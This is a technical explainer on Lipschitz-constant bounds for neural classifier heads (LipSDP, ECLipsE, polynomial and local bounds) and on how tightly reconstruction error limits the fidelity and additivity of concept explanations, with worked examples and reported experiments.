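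For the head ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), setting both multipliers to 1 simplifies the left side of the condition to 2δ(q₁ − q₂) − (q₁ − q₂)², which is never more than δ². So ρ = 1, and the bound is exact. For the badly scaled version, the multipliers 0.01 and 100 also give ρ = 1, so LipSDP needs no separate rescaling. The LipSDP bound is also never worse than the three-norm bound with the best scales, because each choice of scales corresponds to a valid choice of multipliers.

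LipSDP-Neuron, the version described here, has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one for the whole layer. It is faster, but its bound for the badly scaled head is about 50, the same as the three-norm bound.

Fazlyab and colleagues timed both on networks with one hidden layer, using a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
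| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 made LipSDP-Neuron nine times slower. At that rate, the 4,096 hidden neurons of the AlexNet head would take about half an hour on the same machine. The time also depends on the number of latent entries, because the matrix has one row for each latent entry and each hidden neuron, or 8,192 rows for AlexNet. One such run is practical for a finished classifier, but 499,500 runs, one for each pair of classes, are not.

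A solver stops at an approximate solution, which may violate the matrix inequality slightly. This need not invalidate the bound. For any diagonal T such that 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ has only positive eigenvalues, the smallest valid ρ is the largest eigenvalue of

W₁ᵀT(2T − W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹TW₁.

So we can discard the solver's ρ, keep its T, and compute an upper bound on this eigenvalue with one of the methods for spectral norms. A poor T loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, so we can improve T with any optimiser and stop at any time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a method of this kind, EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. Reaching the optimum can be hard in practice. On networks with 30 or more layers, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* found that LipDiff, a method based on eigenvalue optimisation, always returned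 values above the product bound.

### The mistake in the non-diagonal version

The 2019 paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, a third version with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, and described it as the most accurate. It is wrong. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two tanh neurons:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

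This function resembles a cosine near zero, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. But LipSDP-Network accepts any positive ρ, so its "upper bound" can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The version relies on the false claim that if one neuron's input rises more than another's, the first neuron's output must rise at least as much as the second's, because both use the same activation. For example, if one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1, the first input rises more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. This happens because the two inputs lie on different parts of the activation function.

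Pauli and colleagues proved that the theorem holds when T is diagonal, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are sound. Any program that uses the pairwise multipliers from the 2019 paper can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant.

### Closed-form bounds and ECLipsE

ECLipsE, a method from 2024, splits LipSDP for a deep network into a sequence of smaller problems, one for each hidden layer, so its running time grows linearly with depth. For a head with one hidden layer, the only problem in the sequence is LipSDP itself, so ECLipsE offers no advantage.

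Its closed-form variant, ECLipsE-Fast, avoids the solver by setting all multipliers to a fixed value. With one hidden layer, it gives

‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂(2I − W₁W₁ᵀ/‖W₁‖²)^(−1/2)‖.

The matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between 1 and 2, so the resulting bound is between 0.71 and 1 times the product. This bound is looser than the three-norm bound when W₂W₁ is close to zero, but it can be tighter in other cases.

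Syed and Hu generalised ECLipsE-Fast in 2025. Their simplest variant, ECLipsE-SN, multiplies the fixed value by a number c between 0 and 2, and c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. With one hidden layer, searching over c is equivalent to solving LipSDP-Layer. It takes one singular value decomposition of W₁ and then one spectral norm for each c we try. A good starting point is the product bound divided by the three-norm bound. This value of c always gives a result at least as good as the three-norm bound. (If the ratio is exactly 2, take c slightly smaller.)

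The table compares the bounds for the two |x| heads and for a head with W₁ = diag(1, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.75, 1). "Rescaled" means each row of W₁ has the same Euclidean norm as the matching column of W₂.

| Bound | \|x\| | \|x\|, badly scaled | Diagonal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Product | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Three-norm | 1 | 50 | 0.88 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 71 | 0.76 |
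| ECLipsE-SN, best c | 1 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Three-norm, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The other closed-form variants allow a different multiplier for each neuron. ECLipsE-GC sets them from row sums of |W₁W₁ᵀ|, and ECLipsE-Shift handles the diagonal of W₁W₁ᵀ separately. On digit classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Shift gave the lowest values, 3% to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC was worse than ECLipsE-Fast at widths of 200 and above. These networks are deeper and much narrower than an AlexNet head, so the percentages may not carry over. All four variants take little compute, so Syed and Hu suggest computing all of them and keeping the smallest.

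### Polynomial optimisation

*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) proposes LiPopt, which treats the unknown slopes as variables in a polynomial. For a head with one output, the polynomial to maximise is W₂DW₁v, where v is a direction of length at most 1 and the slopes on the diagonal of D lie between 0 and 1.

To prove that the maximum is at most λ, LiPopt writes λ minus the polynomial as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For |x|, the polynomial is v(s₁ − s₂), with v between −1 and 1 and both slopes between 0 and 1. Let u = (v + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

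1 − v(s₁ − s₂) = (1 − u)(1 − s₂) + u(1 − s₁) + (1 − u)s₁ + us₂.

No term on the right can be negative, so the constant is at most 1. For larger heads, a linear program searches for such a sum. Allowing higher-degree terms tightens the bound but makes the program grow quickly. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the program has about 1.5 million variables at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. A head with 4,096 latent entries and 4,096 hidden neurons would need about 134 million variables at degree 2.

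Latorre and colleagues reduce this by leaving out terms that link unconnected neurons. They tested LiPopt on a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 95% of its weights removed, measuring input changes by the largest change in any entry (the ∞-norm). For the score of the digit 8, sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2 on the true constant. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4, so its best bound was within 5% of the true constant. The product bound was 691.5.

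These bounds also hold for Euclidean errors, because the largest absolute entry of an error never exceeds its Euclidean norm. They can be much too large, however, since the ∞-norm constant can be up to √d times the Euclidean one for d latent entries. LiPopt can use the Euclidean norm directly, but the paper reports no experiments with it. For dense heads with thousands of neurons, LipSDP is more practical.

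### Slopes that cannot occur together

All of these methods let each neuron's slope vary independently of the others. This can make even the best of them loose. For example, the true constant is 1 for the head from the previous section that computes

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

but W₂W₁ is 2, since W₁ has the entries 1 and −1 and W₂ is (1, −1). The product is 2, and the three-norm bound is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. LipSDP also gives 2, because its constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1 at the same time, which never happens in this head. Rescaling doesn't help, because the weights are already balanced.

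A method that ignores the biases cannot give a bound below 2, because a bias of 1 on each neuron raises the true constant to 2 without changing the weights.

The problem disappears when W₁ has full row rank, so it matters mainly for heads whose hidden layer is wider than the latent vector.

### When a local bound helps

A local bound covers only latent vectors in a ball of radius r around a given z, so it can use the biases. Let wⱼ be row j of W₁. Within the ball, the input of neuron j differs from its value at z, wⱼ · z + bⱼ, by at most r‖wⱼ‖. If |wⱼ · z + bⱼ| is larger than that, a ReLU neuron can't switch between on and off within the ball.

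Let D have a 1 for neurons that are always on, a 0 for those that are always off, and ½ for the undecided ones. The three-norm argument then gives the local bound

‖W₂DW₁‖ + ½‖W₂ᵁ‖‖W₁ᵁ‖,

where W₂ᵁ and W₁ᵁ contain only the columns and rows of the undecided neurons. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 3 with r = 1, neither neuron is undecided, and the bound is 1, which is exact. At x = 0.5 with the same r, both are undecided and the bound is 2 again.

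*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* applies the same idea to LipSDP by giving each neuron its own slope range. For tanh, the range narrows gradually. If a neuron's input stays between 1 and 3, its slope stays between 0.01 and 0.42. The paper's explicit formula for the largest tanh slope gives too small a value if the input range includes 0, where the slope is 1, so an implementation has to treat this case separately.

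On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small gradients, local bounds over balls of radius at most ½ certified radii 6.14 times as large on average as the product bound did. For large balls, the paper recommends global methods, because the local bound approaches the global one and takes longer to compute.

Concept explanations often fall into the second case. If we ignore the biases, a ReLU neuron is decided only if the cosine between wⱼ and z is larger in absolute value than r/‖z‖. In the experiments by Fel and colleagues, the relative reconstruction errors were above 0.5. At 0.5, a neuron is decided only if z lies within 60° of wⱼ or −wⱼ. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so few neurons would be decided unless training had aligned them with z.

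A local bound also must be recomputed for every image, and it doesn't apply to reconstructions outside the ball. We don't need a bound once we know the reconstruction, so local bounds are most useful when we know only the latent vector and can be sure the reconstruction error is small.

### A practical order

For a head with one hidden layer, a sensible order is:

1. Choose the output that the explanation concerns, and take the matching row or row difference of W₂.
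2. Merge any batch normalisation into W₁, rescale the neurons, and compute the product and three-norm bounds. Use upper bounds for all three spectral norms, for example from Gram iteration.
3. Search over c with ECLipsE-SN on the rescaled matrices if the slopes lie between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the best result with a lower bound, such as the one from a greedy search over on/off patterns if W₁ has full row rank. If the two numbers are close, stop.
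5. Run LipSDP-Neuron if the gap is still large, and recompute ρ from the multipliers it returns.
6. Try local bounds if the reconstruction errors are small compared with the latent vectors, or if the hidden layer is wider than the latent vector.

LiPopt is worth trying for small or heavily pruned heads. ECLipsE becomes useful with two or more hidden layers, because it then solves smaller problems than LipSDP.

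## How tight are the guarantees for concept explanations of a linear head?

Kůr and colleagues cut a ResNet-50 before its last layer and measured a fidelity error of about a quarter of the guaranteed limit, L × RE. When they cut the network earlier, before it averages over the image, the error was about a tenth of the limit. Each ratio varied little across the five concept methods they tried.

### The ResNet-50 experiment

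The experiment used the trained ResNet-50 that PyTorch distributes. For each of three random seeds, Kůr and colleagues drew 25,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, fitted the concept autoencoders on half of them, and computed all errors on the other half. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with each of these methods:

- PCA
- NMF
- k-means, with weights that can spread over several cluster centres
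- a sparse autoencoder with a linear decoder
- an autoencoder with a hidden ReLU layer in its decoder

At the earlier cut, each image had 49 latent vectors, one per location. The methods processed each vector separately, so every concept had 49 coefficients per image.

The head is linear at both cuts, so L is known exactly: ‖W‖ before the last layer and ‖W‖/7 before the averaging.

The table gives the tightness ratio FE / (L × RE) with 5 concepts and with 50.

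| Method | Before last layer, 5 concepts | 50 concepts | Before averaging, 5 concepts | 50 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| NMF | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| k-means | 0.267 | 0.262 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.269 | 0.264 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Nonlinear autoencoder | 0.268 | 0.250 | 0.104 | 0.092 |

The ratios differed little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002. Using more concepts lowered both RE and FE, so the explanations became more accurate, but FE fell slightly faster than RE.

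### An exact formula for the fidelity error

The spectral norm bounds the effect of an error in the worst possible direction. For a linear head, we can replace this bound with an exact formula that uses the directions of the actual errors.

Let δ be the reconstruction error of one image. The squared change in its scores, ‖Wδ‖², is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix WδδᵀWᵀ. Averaging over the images gives

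FE² = trace(W Σ Wᵀ), where Σ is the average of δδᵀ.

Σ is the second-moment matrix of the error. Its diagonal contains the mean squared error of each latent entry, so RE² is the trace of Σ. We don't subtract the mean error, because an error that is the same for every image also changes the scores.

Now let eᵢ be the mean squared error along the right singular vector vᵢ. Then

FE² = σ₁²e₁ + σ₂²e₂ + … and RE² = e₁ + e₂ + ….

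The guarantee replaces every singular value σᵢ with the largest, σ₁. The square of the tightness ratio is therefore an average of (σᵢ/σ₁)², weighted by the share of the squared error in each singular direction.

The example head with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) has squared singular values of 18 along (1, 0) and 2 along (0, 1). Suppose two autoencoders both have RE = 0.5 but make their errors in different directions.

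| | Autoencoder A | Autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error along (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Mean squared error along (0, 1) | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| RE | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed limit on FE | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| FE | 0.81 | 2.08 |
| Root mean squared error in the gap between the scores | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The guarantee is the same for A and B, but B's fidelity error is more than twice A's. B still preserves the gap between the two scores, which decides the prediction, much better than A does, because most of B's error shifts both scores by about the same amount.

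In the matrix M = WΣWᵀ, the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ is the mean squared error of the score of class i, and Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ is the mean squared error of the gap between classes i and j. For ImageNet, a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix covers all 499,500 pairs of classes. Σ doesn't depend on the head, so we can reuse it for a different linear head on the same encoder.

### Alignment

Before the last layer, the tightness ratio is what Kůr and colleagues call the alignment, or how much of the error lies along the directions that W amplifies most. The measured value of about 0.26 means that the weighted average of (σᵢ/σ₁)² is about 0.07, so a typical error changes the scores about a quarter as much as an error of the same length along v₁.

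Kůr and colleagues conclude that the errors are spread over many directions. The latent vector has 2,048 entries and W has only 1,000 rows, so at least 1,048 mutually perpendicular directions have no effect on the scores. If the errors were spread evenly over all 2,048 directions, the alignment could be at most √(1000/2048) ≈ 0.70, and it would equal 0.26 if ‖W‖_F² were about 140 times ‖W‖².

The alignment probably varies so little between methods because 50 concepts are few compared with 2,048 latent entries. All five methods capture some of the strongest patterns in the latent vectors and lose most of the rest, so their errors have a similar Σ.

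The PCA results suggest that the extra concepts capture directions that matter somewhat more to the head than those still missing. Going from 5 to 50 components removes the part of the error along components 6 to 50. On the images used for fitting, this part is uncorrelated with the remaining error, so the squared alignment with 5 components is a weighted average of the squared alignments of the two parts. The alignment falls from 0.270 to 0.261, so the removed part must have had an alignment above 0.270.

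Reconstruction training alone does not determine these directions. Deshpande (2026, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*) constructed two reconstructions with equal error and sparsity, each of which preserves a linear readout that the other damages. Deshpande also trained sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 small with an extra loss term for such readouts. Readout error fell by 10.6% to 11.4% across three runs, while reconstruction error stayed within 0.4% of the level from ordinary training. These readouts are linear models newly fitted to the reconstructed vectors, so the result does not directly apply to a classifier's fixed head. For a fixed head, the trace formula gives the quantity to reduce.

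### Spatial coherence

At the earlier cut, the head averages over the 49 locations, and errors that point in different directions partly cancel. Kůr and colleagues measure how much survives with the spatial coherence, which is

√49 × (root mean squared length of the averaged error) / (root mean squared length of the error on the whole grid).

The tightness ratio at this cut is the alignment times the spatial coherence, which is 1 if the error is identical at every location. With 5 PCA concepts, for example, the ratio is 0.270 × 0.394 ≈ 0.106.

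The measured coherence is between 0.37 and 0.40. If the errors at different locations were uncorrelated and averaged to zero, the coherence would be 1/7 ≈ 0.14. If every pair of locations has the same correlation c, the squared coherence is (1 + 48c)/49, so a coherence of 0.38 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. We would expect some correlation because neighbouring locations often show the same object.

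Averaging the error over the locations before applying ‖W‖ avoids this part of the slack and raises the ratio from about 0.10 to about 0.26.

### Could another head recover more from the concepts?

A large fidelity error can mean that the concepts have lost information the head needs. It can also mean that the information is still in the coefficients but the decoder and the original head make poor use of it. To tell these apart, Kůr and colleagues define the model completeness error, MCE, as the smallest root mean squared error that any function of the concept coefficients could achieve when predicting the original scores. The decoder followed by the original head is one such function, so

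MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

MCE is hard to measure because the definition allows every possible function. On a fixed set of images, a lookup table from coefficients to scores would have no error at all, provided that no two images had the same coefficients. Such a table would be useless for new images. Kůr and colleagues therefore fitted new heads on one half of the images and tested them on the other half. They tried two kinds:

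1. A refitted version of the decoder and head. With a linear decoder, this is a least-squares fit from the coefficients to the scores.
2. The original decoder and head plus a correction computed by a small neural network.

The ratio of the smaller of the two errors to FE ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, so the new heads removed at most about 9% of the error. The lowest ratio, 0.908, came with 25 PCA concepts before the last layer.

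This ratio can show that FE is larger than MCE, but not that they are close. The error of a fitted head is at least MCE, so a ratio of 0.91 means that MCE is at most 91% of FE, apart from sampling error. A ratio of 1.00 means only that neither of the new heads did better, and an untested head might.

For k-means before the last layer, the ratio was 1.000 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. There is also a separate argument that FE is close to MCE in this case. Almost all the weight is on one cluster centre, so the coefficients give little information beyond which cluster an image belongs to. The best prediction from the cluster alone, in squared error, is the average score vector of its images. The decoder returns the cluster's average latent vector, which a linear head maps to that average score vector, so no other head can do much better.

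### When the bound adds something

When we have the rebuilt vectors, measuring the error directly is better than bounding it. Running the head on one rebuilt vector takes about 2 million multiplications, far fewer than running the encoder.

The bound isn't needed for the average error on new images either, if they come from the same source as the test images. Suppose that we fix the autoencoder, draw N new images independently, and average some quantity that always lies between 0 and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

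B × √(ln(1/p) / (2N))

except with probability p. With 12,500 images, B = 1 and p = 0.05, this margin is about 0.011. If 4% of the predictions changed in the test, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5.1%. Class scores have no upper limit, so the method doesn't apply to FE itself, but it does work for changed predictions and for changes in probabilities.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) applied this approach to language models in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. They replaced the activations at one layer with the output of a sparse autoencoder, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the prediction loss changed. They capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, so that Hoeffding's inequality applied. In Llama-3-8B, the loss changed by 0.92 bits on average at layer 30 and by 10.42 bits at layer 4.

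They then combined these measurements into an upper limit on the original model's average loss. At layer 30, with 10,000 test sequences, the limit was 7.92 bits, compared with a measured loss of 5.29 bits and a loss of 16.97 bits for a uniform guess. At layers 4 to 16, no number of test sequences would have brought the limit below the loss of a uniform guess, because the errors at early layers were larger and the following layers amplified them more. A product of spectral norms over that many layers would probably be far too large to be useful, so sampling is the better choice there. But the limit applies only to the average loss, and the loss on a single input can be much higher.

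Neither measurements nor sampling covers errors that we cannot observe in advance. A bound from the spectral norm is useful in these cases:

- **Worst-case errors.** New inputs may differ from the test images, or someone may choose them to cause trouble, so the errors could point along v₁.
- **Setting a target before training.** If L = 4 and we want to guarantee FE ≤ 1 for any concept method, RE must be at most 0.25. With an alignment of 0.26, an RE of about 0.96 would be enough in practice, but we can't know the alignment in advance.
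- **Missing data.** Sometimes we know only the reconstruction error, for example from a published table, and can't run the head on the rebuilt vectors.

The worst-case guarantee also needs a limit on the length of each new error, which RE does not provide because it is an average. With an RE of 0.5 on 12,500 images, one image could have an error of 0.5 × √12,500 ≈ 56 if the others had none. With L = 4, the limit is 2 for FE and 224 for that one image.

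### Does reconstruction error control predictions at all?

Bhusal and colleagues justify their method, FACE, with the objection described earlier, that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". Their full example also includes a softmax that first multiplies the linear head's scores by a fixed gain a, which can further magnify a tiny error.

But a, like W, is fixed once a classifier is trained. With the gain, the constant of ½ that Nair proved for softmax becomes a/2. If p and q are the probabilities before and after reconstruction, then

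‖p − q‖ ≤ (a/2) ‖W‖ ‖δ‖.

So a small enough reconstruction error does guarantee a small change in the probabilities. The example shows only that no single error threshold works for every classifier.

The more serious problem is that the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Two probability vectors never differ by more than √2, so the inequality is informative only if ‖δ‖ is below 2√2 / (a‖W‖). For the example head, with ‖W‖ = 4.24, this threshold is 0.67 without a gain and 0.067 with a gain of 10.

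Bhusal and colleagues measured much larger errors. For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the lowest mean squared error of any method was 0.296 per latent entry. With 512 entries, this gives RE = √(512 × 0.296) ≈ 12.3. At that error, the guarantee would be informative only if ‖W‖ were below 0.23. PyTorch's default initial weights give each row of such a head a length of about 0.58, and the spectral norm is never smaller than the length of the longest row. The bound is therefore valid but very probably useless here.

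### The evidence from FACE

Bhusal and colleagues measured the change in the probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …,

which is 0 when p and q are equal and grows as they diverge. They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT, which train only on reconstruction. The table shows their results for a ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class.

| Method | ImageNet, squared error | ImageNet, KL | COCO, squared error | COCO, KL |
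|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.596 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 0.600 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.462 | 0.458 |

On ImageNet, the method with the lowest reconstruction error (RE) changed the probabilities most, which is good evidence that we can't rank methods by RE alone. The result is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, which allows any FE between 0 and L × RE. FE was nearly proportional to RE in the ResNet-50 experiment, but there Kůr and colleagues compared scores instead of probabilities and fitted one set of concepts to images from all classes.

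Even when a reconstruction keeps the predicted class, the probabilities can change a lot. For the ImageNet class "English springer", ICE and CRAFT kept the correct labels but had a high KL divergence. FACE kept every label in every class tested, including the COCO class "train", where CRAFT kept only 40%.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on many more classes, which helps show how typical the 40% is. Its co-authors include FACE's first author. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after reconstruction.

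| Method | ImageNet, 500 classes | Places365, 364 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| FACE | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| LAD | 100.0% | 100.0% |

LAD, the paper's new method, trains on reconstruction error alone. A language model proposes 25 named concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well each location in an image fits each name. LAD keeps these scores fixed as the coefficients and learns only the concept directions. Akash and colleagues justify omitting a prediction term with the same argument as the Lipschitz bound: the averaging and the head are linear, so a small reconstruction error limits the change in the class scores.

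The collapse on "train" is therefore unusual. But keeping the predicted class is also an easy test when the concepts are fitted to one class at a time, because every rebuilt vector mixes patterns from images of that class. The ResNet-50 experiment is harder because it uses at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes. In that experiment, FE on the score of the predicted class alone was about 6. Changing that score by 6 with the other scores fixed changes the odds of the class by a factor of about 400.

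### The KL penalty

FACE minimises the sum of half the squared reconstruction error and λ × KL(p‖q), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bhusal and colleagues justify it with Pinsker's inequality:

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q)).

For p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.193. The inequality limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.62, and the actual change is 0.6. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, this limit contains no constant from the head, so large weights can't make it loose. But it has the same practical drawback, because we need p and q to compute the KL divergence, and with those we can calculate the change directly. The KL divergence is mainly useful as a training objective.

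Bhusal and colleagues also tried penalising the squared error of the scores, which for a linear head is FE² up to a constant, instead of using the KL penalty. This gave a KL divergence of 0.315, compared with 0.220 for the KL penalty. One likely reason for the higher divergence is that the squared error also penalises shifts common to all scores, which don't affect the probabilities.

It is less clear how much the penalty itself contributes to FACE's results on ImageNet. In an appendix, Bhusal and colleagues varied λ over 45 orders of magnitude. The last column gives the limit from Pinsker's inequality.

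| λ | Mean KL | Mean total change in probabilities | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 | 0.777 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 | 0.976 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 | 1.868 |

The limit holds in every row, and the true change is about 68% to 83% of it. But in the sweep, every λ above a negligible penalty raised the KL divergence. The recommended λ for ImageNet is 10⁻⁵, where the sweep gives a KL divergence of 0.302, while the main comparison gives 0.220. The two sets of numbers don't match, and 0.302 would be worse than CRAFT's 0.240.

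Other parts of the method may explain some of its advantage. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with ones from a singular value decomposition cut the KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. The case for the penalty is stronger on CelebA, a dataset of faces, where the classifier had only four classes and λ was 10⁵. FACE reached a KL divergence of 0.021 on that dataset, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT.

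Preserving the predictions doesn't show which concepts the classifier relies on. To test this, Akash and colleagues set concepts to zero, starting with the most important, and averaged the drop in accuracy to get a deletion score. A higher score means the top concepts matter more to the prediction. When they replaced LAD's fixed coefficients with learned ones, which turns it into ordinary NMF, the rebuilt vectors still kept 100% of the predictions, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507.

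## What can be guaranteed when the explained part is nonlinear?

Concept explanations usually give each concept a contribution to the prediction, and readers expect the contributions to add up to the model's output. The sum is exact if the decoder and the head are both linear. If either has a hidden layer, the sum is generally off by an amount that depends on how fast the gradient changes. In smooth networks, a second constant, M, limits this rate of change, and we can bound M with a spectral norm. The Lipschitz constant does not limit the rate, and ReLU networks generally have no finite M.

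### Three rules for scoring a concept

The decoded head γ(v) = g(D(v)) turns the concept coefficients v into one output, such as a class score. The baseline γ(0) is the output when every coefficient is zero. Kůr and colleagues study three rules for a concept's contribution:

- Insertion takes the output with only this concept present and subtracts the baseline.
- Occlusion takes the output with all concepts present and subtracts the output with this concept set to zero.
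- Gradient times input multiplies the concept's coefficient by the slope of γ in that coefficient, measured at the image's own coefficients.

For example, suppose one unit of concept A adds (1, 0) to a two-entry latent vector, and one unit of concept B adds (1, 1). If the gap between two class scores is z₁ + 2z₂, the decoded gap is v_A + 3v_B. An image with both coefficients equal to 1 has a gap of 4. The sigmoid of the gap gives the probability of the leading class, which is 0.982 for this image and 0.5 at the baseline.

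| Rule | Gap: A | B | Sum | Probability: A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.231 | 0.453 | 0.684 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 0.280 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Actual change from baseline | | | 4 | | | 0.482 |

All three rules give the same result for the gap because the decoded gap is affine. Each coefficient has one fixed slope, so the effect of a concept doesn't depend on the other concepts. Kůr and colleagues prove this for every affine γ, even if the encoder is nonlinear. In their ResNet-50 experiment, the contributions for each of the four methods with linear decoders summed to the rebuilt model's score to within 0.00002, which is rounding error.

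The sigmoid is steep near the baseline and almost flat at a gap of 4, so insertion gives large contributions and gradient times input gives tiny ones. The rules also disagree about relative importance. Concept B gets about twice as much credit as A under insertion, three times as much under gradient times input, and 8.5 times as much under occlusion. So even with a linear head, the rules no longer agree when the explained output is a probability instead of a score.

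The additivity error, ADD, is the root mean squared difference between the rebuilt model's output and the baseline plus the contributions. For the single image above, it is 0.20 for insertion and occlusion and 0.41 for gradient times input. Kůr and colleagues also define an attribution error, ATE, which compares the same sum with the original classifier's output. By the triangle inequality,

ATE ≤ FE + ADD.

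If γ is affine, ADD is zero and ATE equals FE, so the bound L × RE also covers the contributions.

A small additivity error doesn't show that the individual contributions are right, because moving credit from one concept to another leaves the sum unchanged. We can make the sum exact for any γ by adding the concepts one at a time and recording each change, but the contributions then depend on the order. If we add A first, it gets 0.231 of the probability, and if we add it last, it gets 0.029. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each concept's contribution over all orders and keeps the sum exact, but computing it directly takes 2ᵏ runs of the decoded head for k concepts.

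### The curvature bound

Suppose that the gradient of γ never changes faster than M times the distance moved:

‖∇γ(v) − ∇γ(v′)‖ ≤ M ‖v − v′‖.

M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and it limits the curvature of γ. Kůr and colleagues prove that all three rules then satisfy

ADD ≤ M × √(mean of ‖C(x)‖⁴),

where C(x) is the vector of concept coefficients for image x. The proof compares γ with a tangent, the affine function that has the same value and gradient as γ at one point:

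1. At distance r from that point, the gradient has changed by at most Mr. Adding up these changes along the way shows that γ differs from its tangent by at most Mr²/2.
2. For insertion, take the tangent at zero. The rebuilt model's output differs from it by at most M‖C(x)‖²/2.
3. Each concept's inserted output also differs from the tangent, by at most M/2 times the squared length of that concept's coefficients. These squared lengths add up to ‖C(x)‖², so the contributions together add at most another M‖C(x)‖²/2.
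4. The tangent itself is affine, so its contributions sum exactly. The total error for the image is therefore at most M‖C(x)‖², and taking the root mean square over images gives the bound.

For occlusion, the same argument works with the tangent at C(x). Gradient times input uses the slopes of that tangent directly, so step 3 adds no error and the bound is half as large.

In the example, the gradient of the probability is (1, 3) times the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid's second derivative is at most 0.096 in absolute value, and (1, 3) has squared length 10, so M is 0.96. The squared length of the coefficients is 2, so the bound is 1.92 for insertion and occlusion, where the error is 0.20, and 0.96 for gradient times input, where the error is 0.41. Both bounds hold, but they aren't useful here because a probability can't change by more than 1.

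The bound grows with the square of the coefficients, so doubling them quadruples it if M stays the same. But the bound doesn't depend on the units of the coefficients. If we double every coefficient and the decoder halves them before using them, M falls by a factor of four and the bound stays the same.

### Bounding M for one hidden layer

Consider a head with one output and one smooth hidden layer, g(z) = w · φ(W₁z + b). Its gradient is W₁ᵀ times a vector whose j-th entry is wⱼ times the slope of neuron j. Let h be the largest absolute value of the second derivative of φ, and compare the gradients at z and z′:

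1. The inputs to the hidden neurons differ by W₁(z − z′), which has length at most ‖W₁‖ ‖z − z′‖.
2. The slope of each neuron changes by at most h times the change in its input. After multiplying by the output weights, the vector of slopes changes by at most h × (largest |wⱼ|) × ‖W₁‖ ‖z − z′‖.
3. Multiplying by W₁ᵀ stretches this by at most ‖W₁‖ again.

Therefore

M ≤ h × (largest |wⱼ|) × ‖W₁‖².

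This is the one-hidden-layer case of a bound for networks of any depth in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020). If the decoder is linear with matrix B, replacing W₁ with W₁B gives the bound for γ. Singla and Feizi suggest using power iteration for the norm, but that would again not give a guarantee.

| Activation | Range of second derivative | h |
|---|---|---|
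| Sigmoid | −0.096 to 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Softplus | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tanh | −0.770 to 0.770 | 0.770 |
| GELU | −0.108 to 0.798 | 0.798 |

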